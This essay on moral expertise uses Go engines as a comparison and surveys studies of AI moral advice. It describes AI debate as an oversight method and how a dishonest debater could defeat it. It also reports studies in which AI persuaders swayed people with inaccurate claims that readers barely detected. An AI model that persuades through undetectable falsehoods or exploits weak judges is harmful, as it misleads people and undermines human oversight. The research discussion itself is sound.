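One possible check is the consequences of following the advice. Suppose the widow gives her money to a charity that treats malaria. Ten years later she may know how many people it treated, and that her daughter could not afford a house. She could learn from these facts that some of what the adviser said was false, for instance if the charity wasted the money. But to decide whether things turned out well, she must weigh her daughter's disappointment against the strangers' lives, and she had asked the adviser how to do that. In Go, by contrast, both players already accept the rule for counting points when the game ends.

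The widow can also check how the verdict fits with the rest of her beliefs. Fan Hui changed his mind about move 37 when he saw how the stone connected with the others. The adviser could try something similar with Singer's comparison of giving to charity with saving a drowning child in a nearby pond. The widow agrees that she should save the child even if it ruins an expensive coat, and she can't see why distance should matter. She can examine each step herself, so this is probably the best test available to her. It shows that her beliefs conflict but not which one to give up, so she could decide that distance matters after all. If she accepts the conclusion, she has her own reasons for it, and she has learned something about the will without having to decide whether the adviser judges better than she does.

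The hardest case is an adviser who can't give reasons like these. David Wu thinks nobody could usefully put into words why move 37 works. Some philosophers, called particularists, think moral knowledge is similar, and that it consists of seeing what counts in each case, with no general principles behind it. Cholbi argues that a particularist could know a great deal about morality and still be unable to serve as an expert for other people, because she couldn't show them why to trust her answer in any given case. People can accept an engine's unexplained move because the engine wins, but the widow would have to accept an unexplained verdict because the adviser had been right about other things, on which the two of them already agreed.

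Time might also help. The widow could put off signing the will, talk to people on both sides and see what she thinks in a year. By Lohmar's argument, she should expect that later judgment to be better than today's, though it may still contain an error she shares with everyone she talks to. Society might one day come to share the adviser's view, but that wouldn't necessarily show that the adviser was right. None of this would force an opponent to concede, as Lee had to when he resigned.

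### Recognizing an expert and deferring to one

Deferring to someone's moral judgment is different from recognizing that it is better than one's own. McGrath describes a man who believes eating meat is wrong because his wife told him so, though it seems fine to him. He may have no evidence that she judges better than he does. Lohmar suggests that someone who has found a moral expert could, instead of deferring, treat the expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence or as a reason to think the question through again.

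Howell gives a reason to doubt that recognition matters as much as the four-step argument implies. People take directions from strangers without checking that they are reliable, and nobody objects. If every source of knowledge needed another to establish its reliability, the checking would never end and nobody would know anything. He asks why moral advice should have to meet a higher standard.

The answer may be that a traveller who follows bad directions soon finds out, and people trust directions in general because many journeys have ended in the right place. Trust on a cognitive island has no such history behind it. Howell argues against a different answer, that widespread disagreement about morality undermines moral testimony. He points out that almost everyone thinks torturing people for fun is wrong, yet someone who believed this only on another person's word would seem even stranger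 than the man who doesn't eat meat.

Howell's example of amnesia supports the idea that something besides recognition is involved. If he forgot his wife's name and discovered that he used to believe it was Lanie, he should believe it again. If he forgot his moral values and discovered that he used to think abortion was wrong, adopting that belief would seem problematic, although he has no more reason to distrust his former self about abortion than about the name. Howell also imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions correctly. He thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it, even if its users knew its answers were true.

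He thinks the fault lies in the person, not in the act of deferring. Young children have to defer to become moral agents at all, a sociopath should often defer, and a person who can't find the answer in time may do something seriously wrong by refusing to defer. He still thinks it would have been better to reach the answer without deferring.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more specific account of what is missing. She claims that testimony can't properly direct people towards the reasons that make an act right, and Steinig (2012) defends this claim against one objection. If the widow gives her money away only because the adviser said so, she may do the right thing without being moved by the strangers' need. This would not matter in Go, because a player's reasons don't affect the score.

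If Howell and Hills are right, people could use a reliable test for superior moral judgment to find out whom to consult, but they would still have a reason to understand the answers for themselves. Howell distinguishes believing what someone tells you from only acting on it, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about how it looks. He thinks acting this way is harmless with shirts but plausibly not in ethics.

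The widow can respond without deferring to the adviser. She can think the adviser is probably wrong and still regard a 28% chance of doing something gravely wrong as too high to ignore. She might study the question for a few months before she signs, or divide the money between her children and the charity. Either way, she would be acting on her own estimate of the risk, which takes the adviser's verdict into account.

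## Whether later agreement can vindicate a moral judgment

The widow has to sign her will without knowing how people will regard her adviser's verdict in two hundred years. People today can look back on past moral judgments in this way, and they say that the early opponents of slavery were ahead of their time and that history proved them right. Perhaps time can confirm a moral judgment, as the result of a game can confirm a judgment in Go.

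If this is right, the four-step argument fails at its second step, the claim that ethics has no outcome that settles who was right. Moral judges would have track records, although it might take generations before anyone could assess them.

### Lay and Bentham

Benjamin Lay (1681–1759) was an English Quaker who turned against slavery after seeing how planters in Barbados treated the people they enslaved. He moved to the Philadelphia area, where a number of Quakers owned slaves. HistoryNet describes him standing outside a meetinghouse one Sunday in the winter of 1733–34, with no coat and one leg bare in the snow. When worshippers warned he would make himself sick, he replied that they pretended compassion for him but felt none for the slaves in their fields, "who go all winter half clad".

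In 1737 Benjamin Franklin published Lay's book, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*. According to Abolition Seminar, it accused individual Quakers and the whole society of complicity in slavery. Smithsonian Magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* (2017) recounts that on 19 September 1738 Lay went to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the main assembly of Quakers in the region, with a sword under his greatcoat and a hollow book containing a bladder of red berry juice. He ran the sword through the book and, in the version in Friends Journal's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, said that God would shed the blood of people who enslaved their fellow creatures.

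The Yearly Meeting disowned Lay that year, meaning it no longer recognized him as a Quaker. By 1776 it had forbidden its members to own slaves. In 2018 the last of the four Quaker meetings that had disowned him formally took its decision back.

It is less clear that the Quakers who expelled Benjamin Lay in 1738 thought he was wrong about slavery. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay*, their stated reasons were that he had never truly been a Quaker and had obtained his travel papers from the Colchester meeting irregularly. Quakers in the World's *Benjamin Lay* adds that a London meeting had disowned him in 1720 and that the Colchester meeting later did much the same. Both had lost patience with him for denouncing ministers who he thought spoke without God's prompting, and this was before he began campaigning against slavery. His book against slavery was his chief offence in Philadelphia,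 but some of the people who expelled him may have objected more to his behavior than to his opinion.

About 1785, when English courts could hang men for sodomy, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote more than sixty manuscript pages arguing that the law should not punish it. He did not publish them, so his contemporaries had no chance to reject the argument. *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham 1978) answers the reasons people gave for the law, that sex between men weakened them, reduced the population and threatened marriage. It also documents how common sex between men was in ancient Greece and Rome. The essay's editor, Louis Crompton, calls it the first known argument for reforming England's law on homosexuality.

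Bentham kept the essay to himself for fear of public outrage. Jesus in Love (2016), a blog on religion and homosexuality, says he wrote more than 500 pages on the subject over fifty years and published none of them. A fragment appeared in 1931 and the whole essay in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalised sex in private between men aged 21 and over in England and Wales.

Bentham's case is better evidence than Lay's in one respect. Later Quakers may have agreed with Lay partly because he and his successors had persuaded them. Parliament can hardly have been following an essay that almost nobody had read, so its agreement with Bentham was closer to the independent kind Goldman thinks a novice should look for. It was not fully independent, because reformers in the 1950s and 1960s relied on John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, and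 Bentham had helped to educate Mill.

### The case of eugenics

The same test gives a very different result when applied to Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He had proposed improving the human race by selective breeding in 1865, when few people took up the idea. By 1912 London was hosting an international eugenics congress, with Winston Churchill among its vice-presidents. The socialist Sidney Webb and the economist John Maynard Keynes also supported the movement. Its followers saw themselves as reformers replacing sentiment with science.

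Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Twenty years later, the US Supreme Court voted 8–1 to let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state called "feeble-minded". American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 under a 1933 law.

Someone in 1927 who judged moral advisers by later agreement would have had to conclude that Galton was right about eugenics. In sixty years his idea had gone from a curiosity to a subject taught at universities, and the US Supreme Court had approved compulsory sterilization. Most people now regard those sterilizations as a grave wrong, so that verdict came too early. But moral opinion has no equivalent of the rules in Go that determine when a game is over. Waiting until an agreement has lasted a long time wouldn't help, because people accepted slavery for thousands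 of years.

Part of the case against eugenics came from an independent check. Its supporters thought that heredity explained most poverty and crime, and that a simple inherited defect caused feeble-mindedness. Geneticists found this to be false. Later research suggests that Carrie Buck had normal intelligence, and her daughter, whom a social worker had judged abnormal as a baby, made the honor roll at school. But most people today would say it was wrong to sterilize Buck against her will even if the science had been right. On that point, the 1927 consensus and today's simply contradict each other, and it would be arbitrary to prefer today's because it is later.

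### What later agreement is worth

Let $R$ be the claim that a reformer is right and $A$ the fact that later generations agree with the reformer. By the rule that Goldman applied to expert opinion, learning $A$ multiplies the odds of $R$ by

$$ \frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(A\mid \neg R)}$$

Later agreement would be strong evidence that a reform was right if mistaken reforms hardly ever prevailed. But if right reforms prevail 60% of the time and mistaken ones 40%, a right reform is only 1.5 times as likely to prevail as a mistaken one, and later agreement raises the probability that a reform was right from 50% to only 60%.

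There is good reason to think mistaken views prevail fairly often. Children learn their morals from the generation before them, so most of the people who judge a past moral change have morals shaped by it. If the slaveholders had won every argument and every war, their descendants would probably remember Lay as a crank. The studies of professional Go players had a similar fault, because they used an engine to grade players who had learned from engines.

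Agreement can also spread because powerful or fashionable people hold a view. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post in the form of a dialogue, compares the spread of liberal values with that of the necktie, which important people wear in France, Russia, China and Nigeria. Nobody concludes from this that ties are objectively correct. One speaker adds that in 1750, after three centuries of Western colonial expansion, inferring moral truth from the spread of a practice would have led people to conclude that colonialism was right.

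People also remember reformers selectively. Lay is famous because his side won. Others in his day denounced accepted practices with equal passion, and hardly anyone now knows their names. A list of vindicated reformers therefore doesn't show how often such people are right.

The result of a game does not have these problems. Shin Jin-seo won the third game of his match against KataGo by 11.5 points, and anyone with the game record can recount the board, whichever player they wanted to win. The reputations of AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78 also changed over time, but the evidence about those moves was KataGo's analysis, not the change in opinion, and the analysis would have been just as good if professionals had ignored it.

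### Showing that a change was a gain

A better defence of Lay would point to his reasons instead of to the number of people who now share them. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains how this could work without neutral ground between the two sides. He observes that students who discuss moral disputes soon ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both parties must accept and that are enough to show which of them is right. For any serious dispute, they then find that the considerations both sides accept don't settle the question, and that at least one side doesn't accept the ones that would. Many people conclude that reason can't decide moral questions.

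Taylor thinks it is a mistake to expect a moral argument to be a proof from the ground up, one that would convince even someone who saw nothing wrong with killing. He doubts that such people are common. Even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on murder. They claimed that their victims weren't fully human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. Someone arguing with such people can start from the moral commitments they already have and show that their excuses for making an exception don't stand up. Taylor calls this arguing *ad hominem*, meaning that it starts from what the other person accepts, not that it insults them.

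Lay's reply in the snow is an argument of this kind. The worshippers who worried about his bare leg in winter already believed that it is bad for a person to suffer from cold, and Lay asked why that didn't apply to the slaves who worked in their fields. The worshippers could have answered only by finding a relevant difference between him and the slaves. Bentham similarly took the harms that the law's defenders said they wanted to prevent and argued that the acts the law punished did not cause them.

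Such an argument can also show that a whole outlook is better than the one it replaced. Taylor takes this idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who applied it to science. Followers of Aristotle and followers of Galileo disagreed even about what a theory of motion should explain, so no test would have satisfied both. But we can tell a convincing story in which moving from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's is a gain in understanding, and there is no equally convincing story in which moving back is a gain. The new outlook can explain why people made the old mistakes, and someone who understands the explanation stops making them. For slavery, the story would be that slaveholders' interests kept them from showing slaves the compassion they showed everyone else.

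Judging a moral change by the reasons for it is a much better test than asking which view won or became popular. This test also plausibly explains why eugenics was wrong. Supporters of compulsory sterilization accepted that the state should normally leave people's bodies alone, but they justified an exception by claiming that some people were a hereditary danger, which was mostly false.

But supporters of a bad outlook can also tell a story of progress. In 1837 the American senator John Calhoun argued that slavery was a "positive good" and that earlier Southerners who had regretted it as an evil had been confused. Eugenicists claimed that religion and sentiment kept their opponents from facing the facts. Calhoun's story depended on false claims about how contented and capable enslaved people were, so much of it could be refuted by checking. Where a story contains no factual error, someone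 still has to judge whether the change was a gain, and people on opposite sides of the change will often judge differently. MacIntyre, for example, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern moral thinking is what remains of an older and better tradition that goes back to Aristotle, so he saw much of what other people call progress as a loss.

### The long convergence on liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks it is evidence of moral truth that so many societies have changed in the same direction. That direction is toward liberalism, which *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) defines broadly as recognizing people's moral equality, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has made slavery illegal.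 No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Governments have mostly given up torture, and women have gained the vote.

Huemer argues that random drift could not explain why moral views have changed in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every society, and in ways that fit a single moral outlook. He compares this to science. Ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois had a different story of its origin, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now give the same account. If people have some ability to recognize moral truths, as he thinks they do, their moral views should slowly converge too.

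His explanation doesn't require moral geniuses. In every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and see some of their society's mistakes. They tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation's reformers start from there. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 that the state should tolerate other religions but refused to extend this to atheists. Later reformers started from Locke's position and extended toleration further.

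Debunkers accept most of the trend and explain it without moral truth. Robin Hanson, an economist, attributes it to wealth, since richer countries hold more of these values and countries acquire them as they grow richer. Huemer answered one version of this explanation by arguing that past aristocrats were rich and secure but were usually the ones oppressing everybody else. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson weakens this answer by pointing out that some behavior depends on how rich a society is, not on how rich a person is within it. For example, rich societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine than poor ones do, while rich people spend a smaller share than poor people do. Hanson also denies that opinions have converged. He thinks they have moved, but that it isn't obvious they differ less than they did thousands of years ago.

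Huemer replied that evolution could not have equipped people to turn liberal when their society becomes rich, since nearly all human societies have been poor. A speaker in the dialogue on Slate Star Codex answers that people don't need a specific adaptation for this. They need no special gene to take an airplane when speed matters and a bus when money does, and they may adjust their morals to circumstances just as flexibly. She also thinks the American South defended slavery because cotton made it profitable, and that the North got credit for resisting a temptation it had hardly faced.

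Huemer's main argument against cultural explanations is that they need too many coincidences, because separate causes would have to explain the end of slavery, the spread of votes for women and the decline of torture, all at about the same time. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that these changes were connected. Campaigners for one cause borrowed arguments and tactics from another. Countries copied, pressured and negotiated with one another, most visibly in the United Nations, where they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after a war that most of them had lived through. They were also industrializing and trading with one another, so they faced similar problems.

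If, as in the earlier figures, a society is 1.5 times as likely to adopt a liberal value when it is true as when it is false, ten societies that adopt it independently multiply the odds that it is true by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A claim that was as likely as not to be true becomes about 98% likely. If nine of the societies simply follow the tenth, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the probability reaches 60%. The number of independent changes is between one and ten, and Hopster's evidence suggests that it is small.

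Shared causes explain why societies moved together, but not why they moved towards equality. Cofnas (2019) proposes in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that most people in any hierarchy dislike being bullied by those at the top, and demand better treatment whenever they have the power to get it. He thinks hunter-gatherer bands overthrew their dominant males for the same reason. People also find it easier to feel for strangers as societies become safer. According to Cofnas, neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so the trend would have occurred whether or not liberalism was true. He concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its rivals.

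Cofnas seems right about what convergence alone can show, but his explanation is less damaging to liberal values than he makes it sound. People who resist slavery because they hate being slaves know something about slavery that their owners don't. Their complaint is a reason to think slavery wrong, and it also helped to end it. Whether that counts as tracking the truth depends on whether their suffering is what makes slavery wrong, which is a moral question. Self-interest can't explain why concern for animals has grown, since animals can't campaign, so Cofnas has to rely on empathy there.

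Huemer can still say that reasoning was partly responsible. Hopster agrees, but thinks that people were making their own views more consistent rather than perceiving independent moral facts. Someone who condemns dog fighting and eats factory-farmed meat, for instance, has to find a relevant difference or give up one of the two. But a person can remove a contradiction by dropping the true belief, and, as Hopster acknowledges, a society can become more consistent as easily by treating fewer people well as by treating more people well. In Carrie Buck's case, for example, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a state that may compel vaccination may also compel sterilization, and that a country that asks its best citizens to die in war may ask a smaller sacrifice of others.

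### Before the agreement comes

Even if Huemer is right that moral opinion moves towards the truth over centuries, the worshippers outside the meetinghouse would still not have known what to think of Lay. Huemer's theory implies that some dissenters judge moral questions better than their contemporaries, but Hopster objects that it doesn't explain how other people could know that a reformer's intuitions are reliable.

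An observer in 1750 who extended the trend would have predicted more colonies, and one in 1912 would have predicted more eugenics. Huemer could answer that eugenics was never liberal, because it treated people as unequal and used force on them. This is true, and some people said so at the time. G. K. Chesterton, the Catholic writer, attacked compulsory eugenics as tyranny in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). But someone who rejects a reform because it violates equality is relying on their own moral judgment and learns nothing further from the trend.

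Huemer's account also implies that the best moral judges would be the hardest to recognize. He holds that people can easily move a short way from their culture's values but rarely a long way. Reformers succeed when they are a little ahead of their culture, as Locke was. Someone who held all of today's liberal beliefs in 1689 would probably have persuaded nobody. Similarly, in the chess experiment where each model taught a slightly stronger one, the smallest models could teach the largest ones almost nothing directly.

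Lay's record would not have helped his listeners either. By 1738 he had quarrelled with two Quaker meetings in England about something else. He also defended animals and would later live in a cave. A cautious Quaker who judged him by his reputation would have ignored him, which would have been reasonable with most people like him.

Lay's argument, however, did not depend on his reputation. The worshippers could have used Taylor's method that same morning, because it required only their own compassion and an honest look at their own fields. If the argument convinced them, they would have had their own reason to free their slaves, whatever they thought of Lay's judgment. But the method works only for conclusions that people can reach from what they already believe. An adviser who did not share their starting point would have nothing to appeal to.

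Debunking is also more useful before agreement comes than after it, if people apply it to the accepted view. A Quaker who owned slaves had a financial reason to think slavery permissible, and Lay had little to gain by opposing it. The judges who approved of sterilization in 1927 ran no risk of undergoing it. Anyone could have noticed these things at the time. They prove little, because convenient beliefs are sometimes true, and because people who demand better treatment for themselves have an interest too. But a slaveholder who noticed his own interest would have had a reason to trust other Quakers' agreement less, since most of those who reassured him would have been slaveholders too.

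## Other evidence that might identify better moral judgment, in people and in AI

An adviser's interests can be a reason to discount the advice, but they are rarely a reason to trust it. In *Artificial moral experts*, the philosophers Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) think people can also recognize good advisers. They suggest looking at how often an adviser answers moral questions correctly, and at whether people who followed the advice now lead better moral lives. They add that an expert can explain the reasons for different courses of action, and that people without special training can recognize a good argument. They believe some AI systems could qualify as moral experts.

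Counting correct answers and judging whether someone's moral life has improved both face the credentials problem, because both require already knowing the right answers. Some other signs of better moral judgment can be checked without knowing the answers. Many people now ask chatbots for moral advice, and researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for several of these signs.

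### Accuracy on the facts

An adviser who gets every fact right may still weigh the facts badly. Older chess engines show how much two such skills can differ. They calculated forced lines, which anyone can check by playing out the moves, far better than any grandmaster, but they misjudged slow, lasting pressure like White's in the Catalan.

Checking facts can even favor the worse adviser. Suppose a verdict is right only when the adviser has the facts right and also weighs them correctly, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. One adviser gets the facts right 99% of the time and the weighing right 60% of the time. Another manages 85% and 80%. Their verdicts are right in

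$$0.99 \times 0.60 = 59\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$$

of cases. Someone who could check only the facts would choose the first adviser.

In people, factual and moral mistakes are probably related, since carelessness and self-interest cause both. The most telling evidence is how an adviser handles facts that count against their own conclusion. A supporter of sterilization who had publicized the school record of Carrie Buck's daughter would have shown that he followed evidence wherever it led. The connection may be weaker in language models. They learn most of their facts from text, while developers shape their moral answers largely in later training, so a model could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other.

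Noticing which facts matter comes closer to moral judgment. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action. It compared rubrics written by leading models with rubrics written by people, each listing what a good analysis of a particular case should cover. The models' rubrics included 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones, and at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall. This is good evidence that models can do the first two steps. It provides little evidence about how well they weigh considerations, just as listing the sensible moves in a chess position doesn't show that a program can choose the best one.

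### Answers that change with the wording

If an adviser answers yes to a question and no to another wording that means the same thing, one answer is wrong, and nobody needs to know which. Let $d$ be the share of such pairs in which a yes-or-no adviser contradicts itself. Each contradictory pair contains one wrong answer out of two, so

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

An adviser who gives opposite verdicts in 20% of pairs of morally equivalent cases is wrong at least 10% of the time, because one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. The same test works in Go, where rotating the board 90 degrees changes nothing under the rules. An engine that rates Black as winning in one orientation and White as winning in the other has misjudged the position once.

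Language models have failed such tests. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment by Albrecht and colleagues on models that had "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. The models made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and simple rewording that kept the moral content the same could reverse their verdicts. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a subtler problem in later research. People often prefer doing nothing to acting when a choice is hard, and the models had a stronger form of this bias. Unlike people, the models also tended to favour either "yes" or "no" as an answer. A model that leans towards "no" may advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain.

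These tests work only if everyone agrees that the change of wording is irrelevant. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that models and people both tended to reject sacrificing some people to save others, but models were more sensitive to whether the dilemma was framed personally. That sensitivity is a mistake only if harming someone with one's own hands is no worse than harming them from a distance, and philosophers disagree about that.

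Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, criticize a proposal for software that would apply each user's declared values without human lapses and biases. They doubt that consistency is the right goal. They argue that people don't have a fixed set of values for such software to apply, and that attending to different features in different situations is a useful ability. For example, people pay close attention to who caused the harm and how bad it was when they blame someone, but care more about the motive when they praise someone. Liu and colleagues don't think this asymmetry is irrational. Their argument is a good reason not to require an adviser to give each feature the same weight in every situation, but an adviser's verdict still shouldn't depend on the grammar of the question.

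An adviser can pass the test without any moral judgment by approving of everything. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters in practice. It tested 13 models on a psychological scale of moral development whose top two stages, 5 and 6, appeal to principles beyond custom and law. Nearly all the models' answers used the language of those stages, whatever the model's size or the dilemma, although most people reason at lower stages. Some models gave reasons that did not fit the action they chose. The researchers suggest that training taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds, though they say their evidence for this is only correlational. A mismatch between reasons and choices is also a contradiction, so an observer can catch it without knowing the right choice.

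A more demanding test changes a detail that should matter and checks whether the answer changes too. Stanford University's course notes *Moral evaluations* illustrate this with two chess positions that differ by one pawn but have completely different tactics. A player who gives the same answer to both hasn't understood either, and anyone can confirm that the pawn matters by playing out the moves. In ethics, people must agree in advance that the detail should change the verdict. Most would agree that it matters whether a patient consented to an operation, but they would disagree about whether it matters how far away a drowning child is, so the test couldn't help the widow with her will.

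Checking for consistency also doesn't show which of two consistent advisers is better. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. ChatGPT's developers had no equivalent of the test games that Stockfish's developers could use to choose between two evaluations.

### Reasons and debates

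Lay did not ask the worshippers in the snow to trust him. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call this kind of teaching inspiration, as opposed to deference. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over a draft, and she finds a statistical mistake that her colleague knew nothing about. In the same way, people could learn from an AI system without first deciding whether it is reliable or means what it says. Landes and colleagues therefore want AI advisers that question users instead of giving verdicts. They mention that professional Go players improved after studying engines, and hope AI advisers might similarly suggest new ways of thinking about morality.

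The comparison with Go is less encouraging than it looks, because players who drew the wrong lesson from an engine's move could find out by losing, while someone who accepts a bad moral argument gets no such correction. Many listeners could follow Senator Calhoun's case for slavery without noticing what was false in it. Reasons a listener can check are still better evidence than a verdict alone, but they protect only against mistakes the listener can notice.

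An opponent might point out the other mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the judge could decide questions too hard for a person to answer alone. In their demonstration, a weak image classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, and one of them argued for the wrong digit. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels chosen at random.

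A dispute about a corner in Go resembles such a debate. Black claims that a group is alive, White plays the stone that seems to kill it, and they continue until a beginner can see who was right. Debate works in these cases because it ends in something simple that the judge can assess, like a pixel or a captured stone. A debate about the widow's will could settle the facts and expose contradictions, but the judge would still have to weigh her daughter against the strangers, which is what the debaters disagreed about. In a debate about slavery in 1738, slave-owning Quaker judges might have rejected the better argument.

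Debate can fail even on factual questions. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't find the faulty step in time. A weak judge may not be able to tell which side's general principles apply, as happened to the beginner in the chess game with lying advisers. Two systems trained against each other may also share a blind spot, and then neither will mention it. KataGo, which trained by playing against itself, had such a blind spot for rings of stones. Experimenters can measure these failures only on questions whose answers they know.

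### What people think of AI moral advice

Most research on moral advice from AI relies on people's ratings of it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 undergraduates why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong and selected the best answers. Some of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the selected answers with answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and showed the pairs to 286 American adults without saying who had written them.

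The participants rated GPT-4 higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Their ratings did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the answers. When the researchers told participants this and asked them to identify the machine's answers, 80% were right more than half the time.

GPT-4's lead was modest, with participants agreeing with its answer on about two more pairs out of ten than with the student's. Nearly everyone already thinks armed robbery is wrong, so on such cases the study measured how well each author explained a familiar verdict. GPT-4's answers were also somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters to the student's 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

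Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. In a companion study, 501 American adults preferred an older model's moral explanations to those of other participants, though the differences were small. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage.

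In the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He thinks it is wrongheaded to trust the average verdict of casual raters over Appiah's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly answered this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by recruiting 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), along with 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. They used 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match. Ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When people had to choose between the two answers,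 they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but with only 18 of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 75%. The experts therefore gave no sign that GPT-4's advice was worse than Appiah's, but the study could easily have missed a difference. Even a clear preference among the experts could have been mistaken, as Go professionals' first opinions of moves 37 and 78 were.

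People's ratings of advice also depend on who they think wrote it. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would rather have a human's advice than an AI's. The other two groups read both answers, and 53.2% preferred the human's in the group that was told who wrote each one, compared with 46.3% in the group that was not. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whatever the actual source, and that they often guessed the source wrong. Participants also tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, perhaps because they expected it from a machine. When AlphaGo played 60 games online anonymously, its opponents' beliefs about who they were playing did not affect how the games were scored.

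Newer models have replaced the ones used in these studies, so people might rate advice from current models even more highly. Higher ratings would be more impressive but no better as evidence of moral judgment.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, pointed out to Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, largely from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how persuasive AI has become. They had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rate it again. A comparison group chatted about something neutral.

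The strongest human opponents in the first study were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the proposals, each spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could earn bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Across the first two studies, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. In another study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

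The advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. By contrast, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol each placed one stone per turn, so AlphaGo could not win by making more moves.

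An AI system without limits made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. The number of claims predicted the change in people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely notice falsehoods, and their sense that the other party had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

Being convinced is evidence for a conclusion only if true claims convince people more often than false ones. In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so someone who was convinced had learned very little about who was right. Having a day to check the claims would help, but checking wouldn't settle how to weigh them.

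Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to teach people the AI systems' techniques, citing the improvement of board-game players as a reason it might work. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters used a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Debaters who learn an AI system's technique still have to type their arguments, whereas a Go player who learns an engine's move can play it as well as the engine can.

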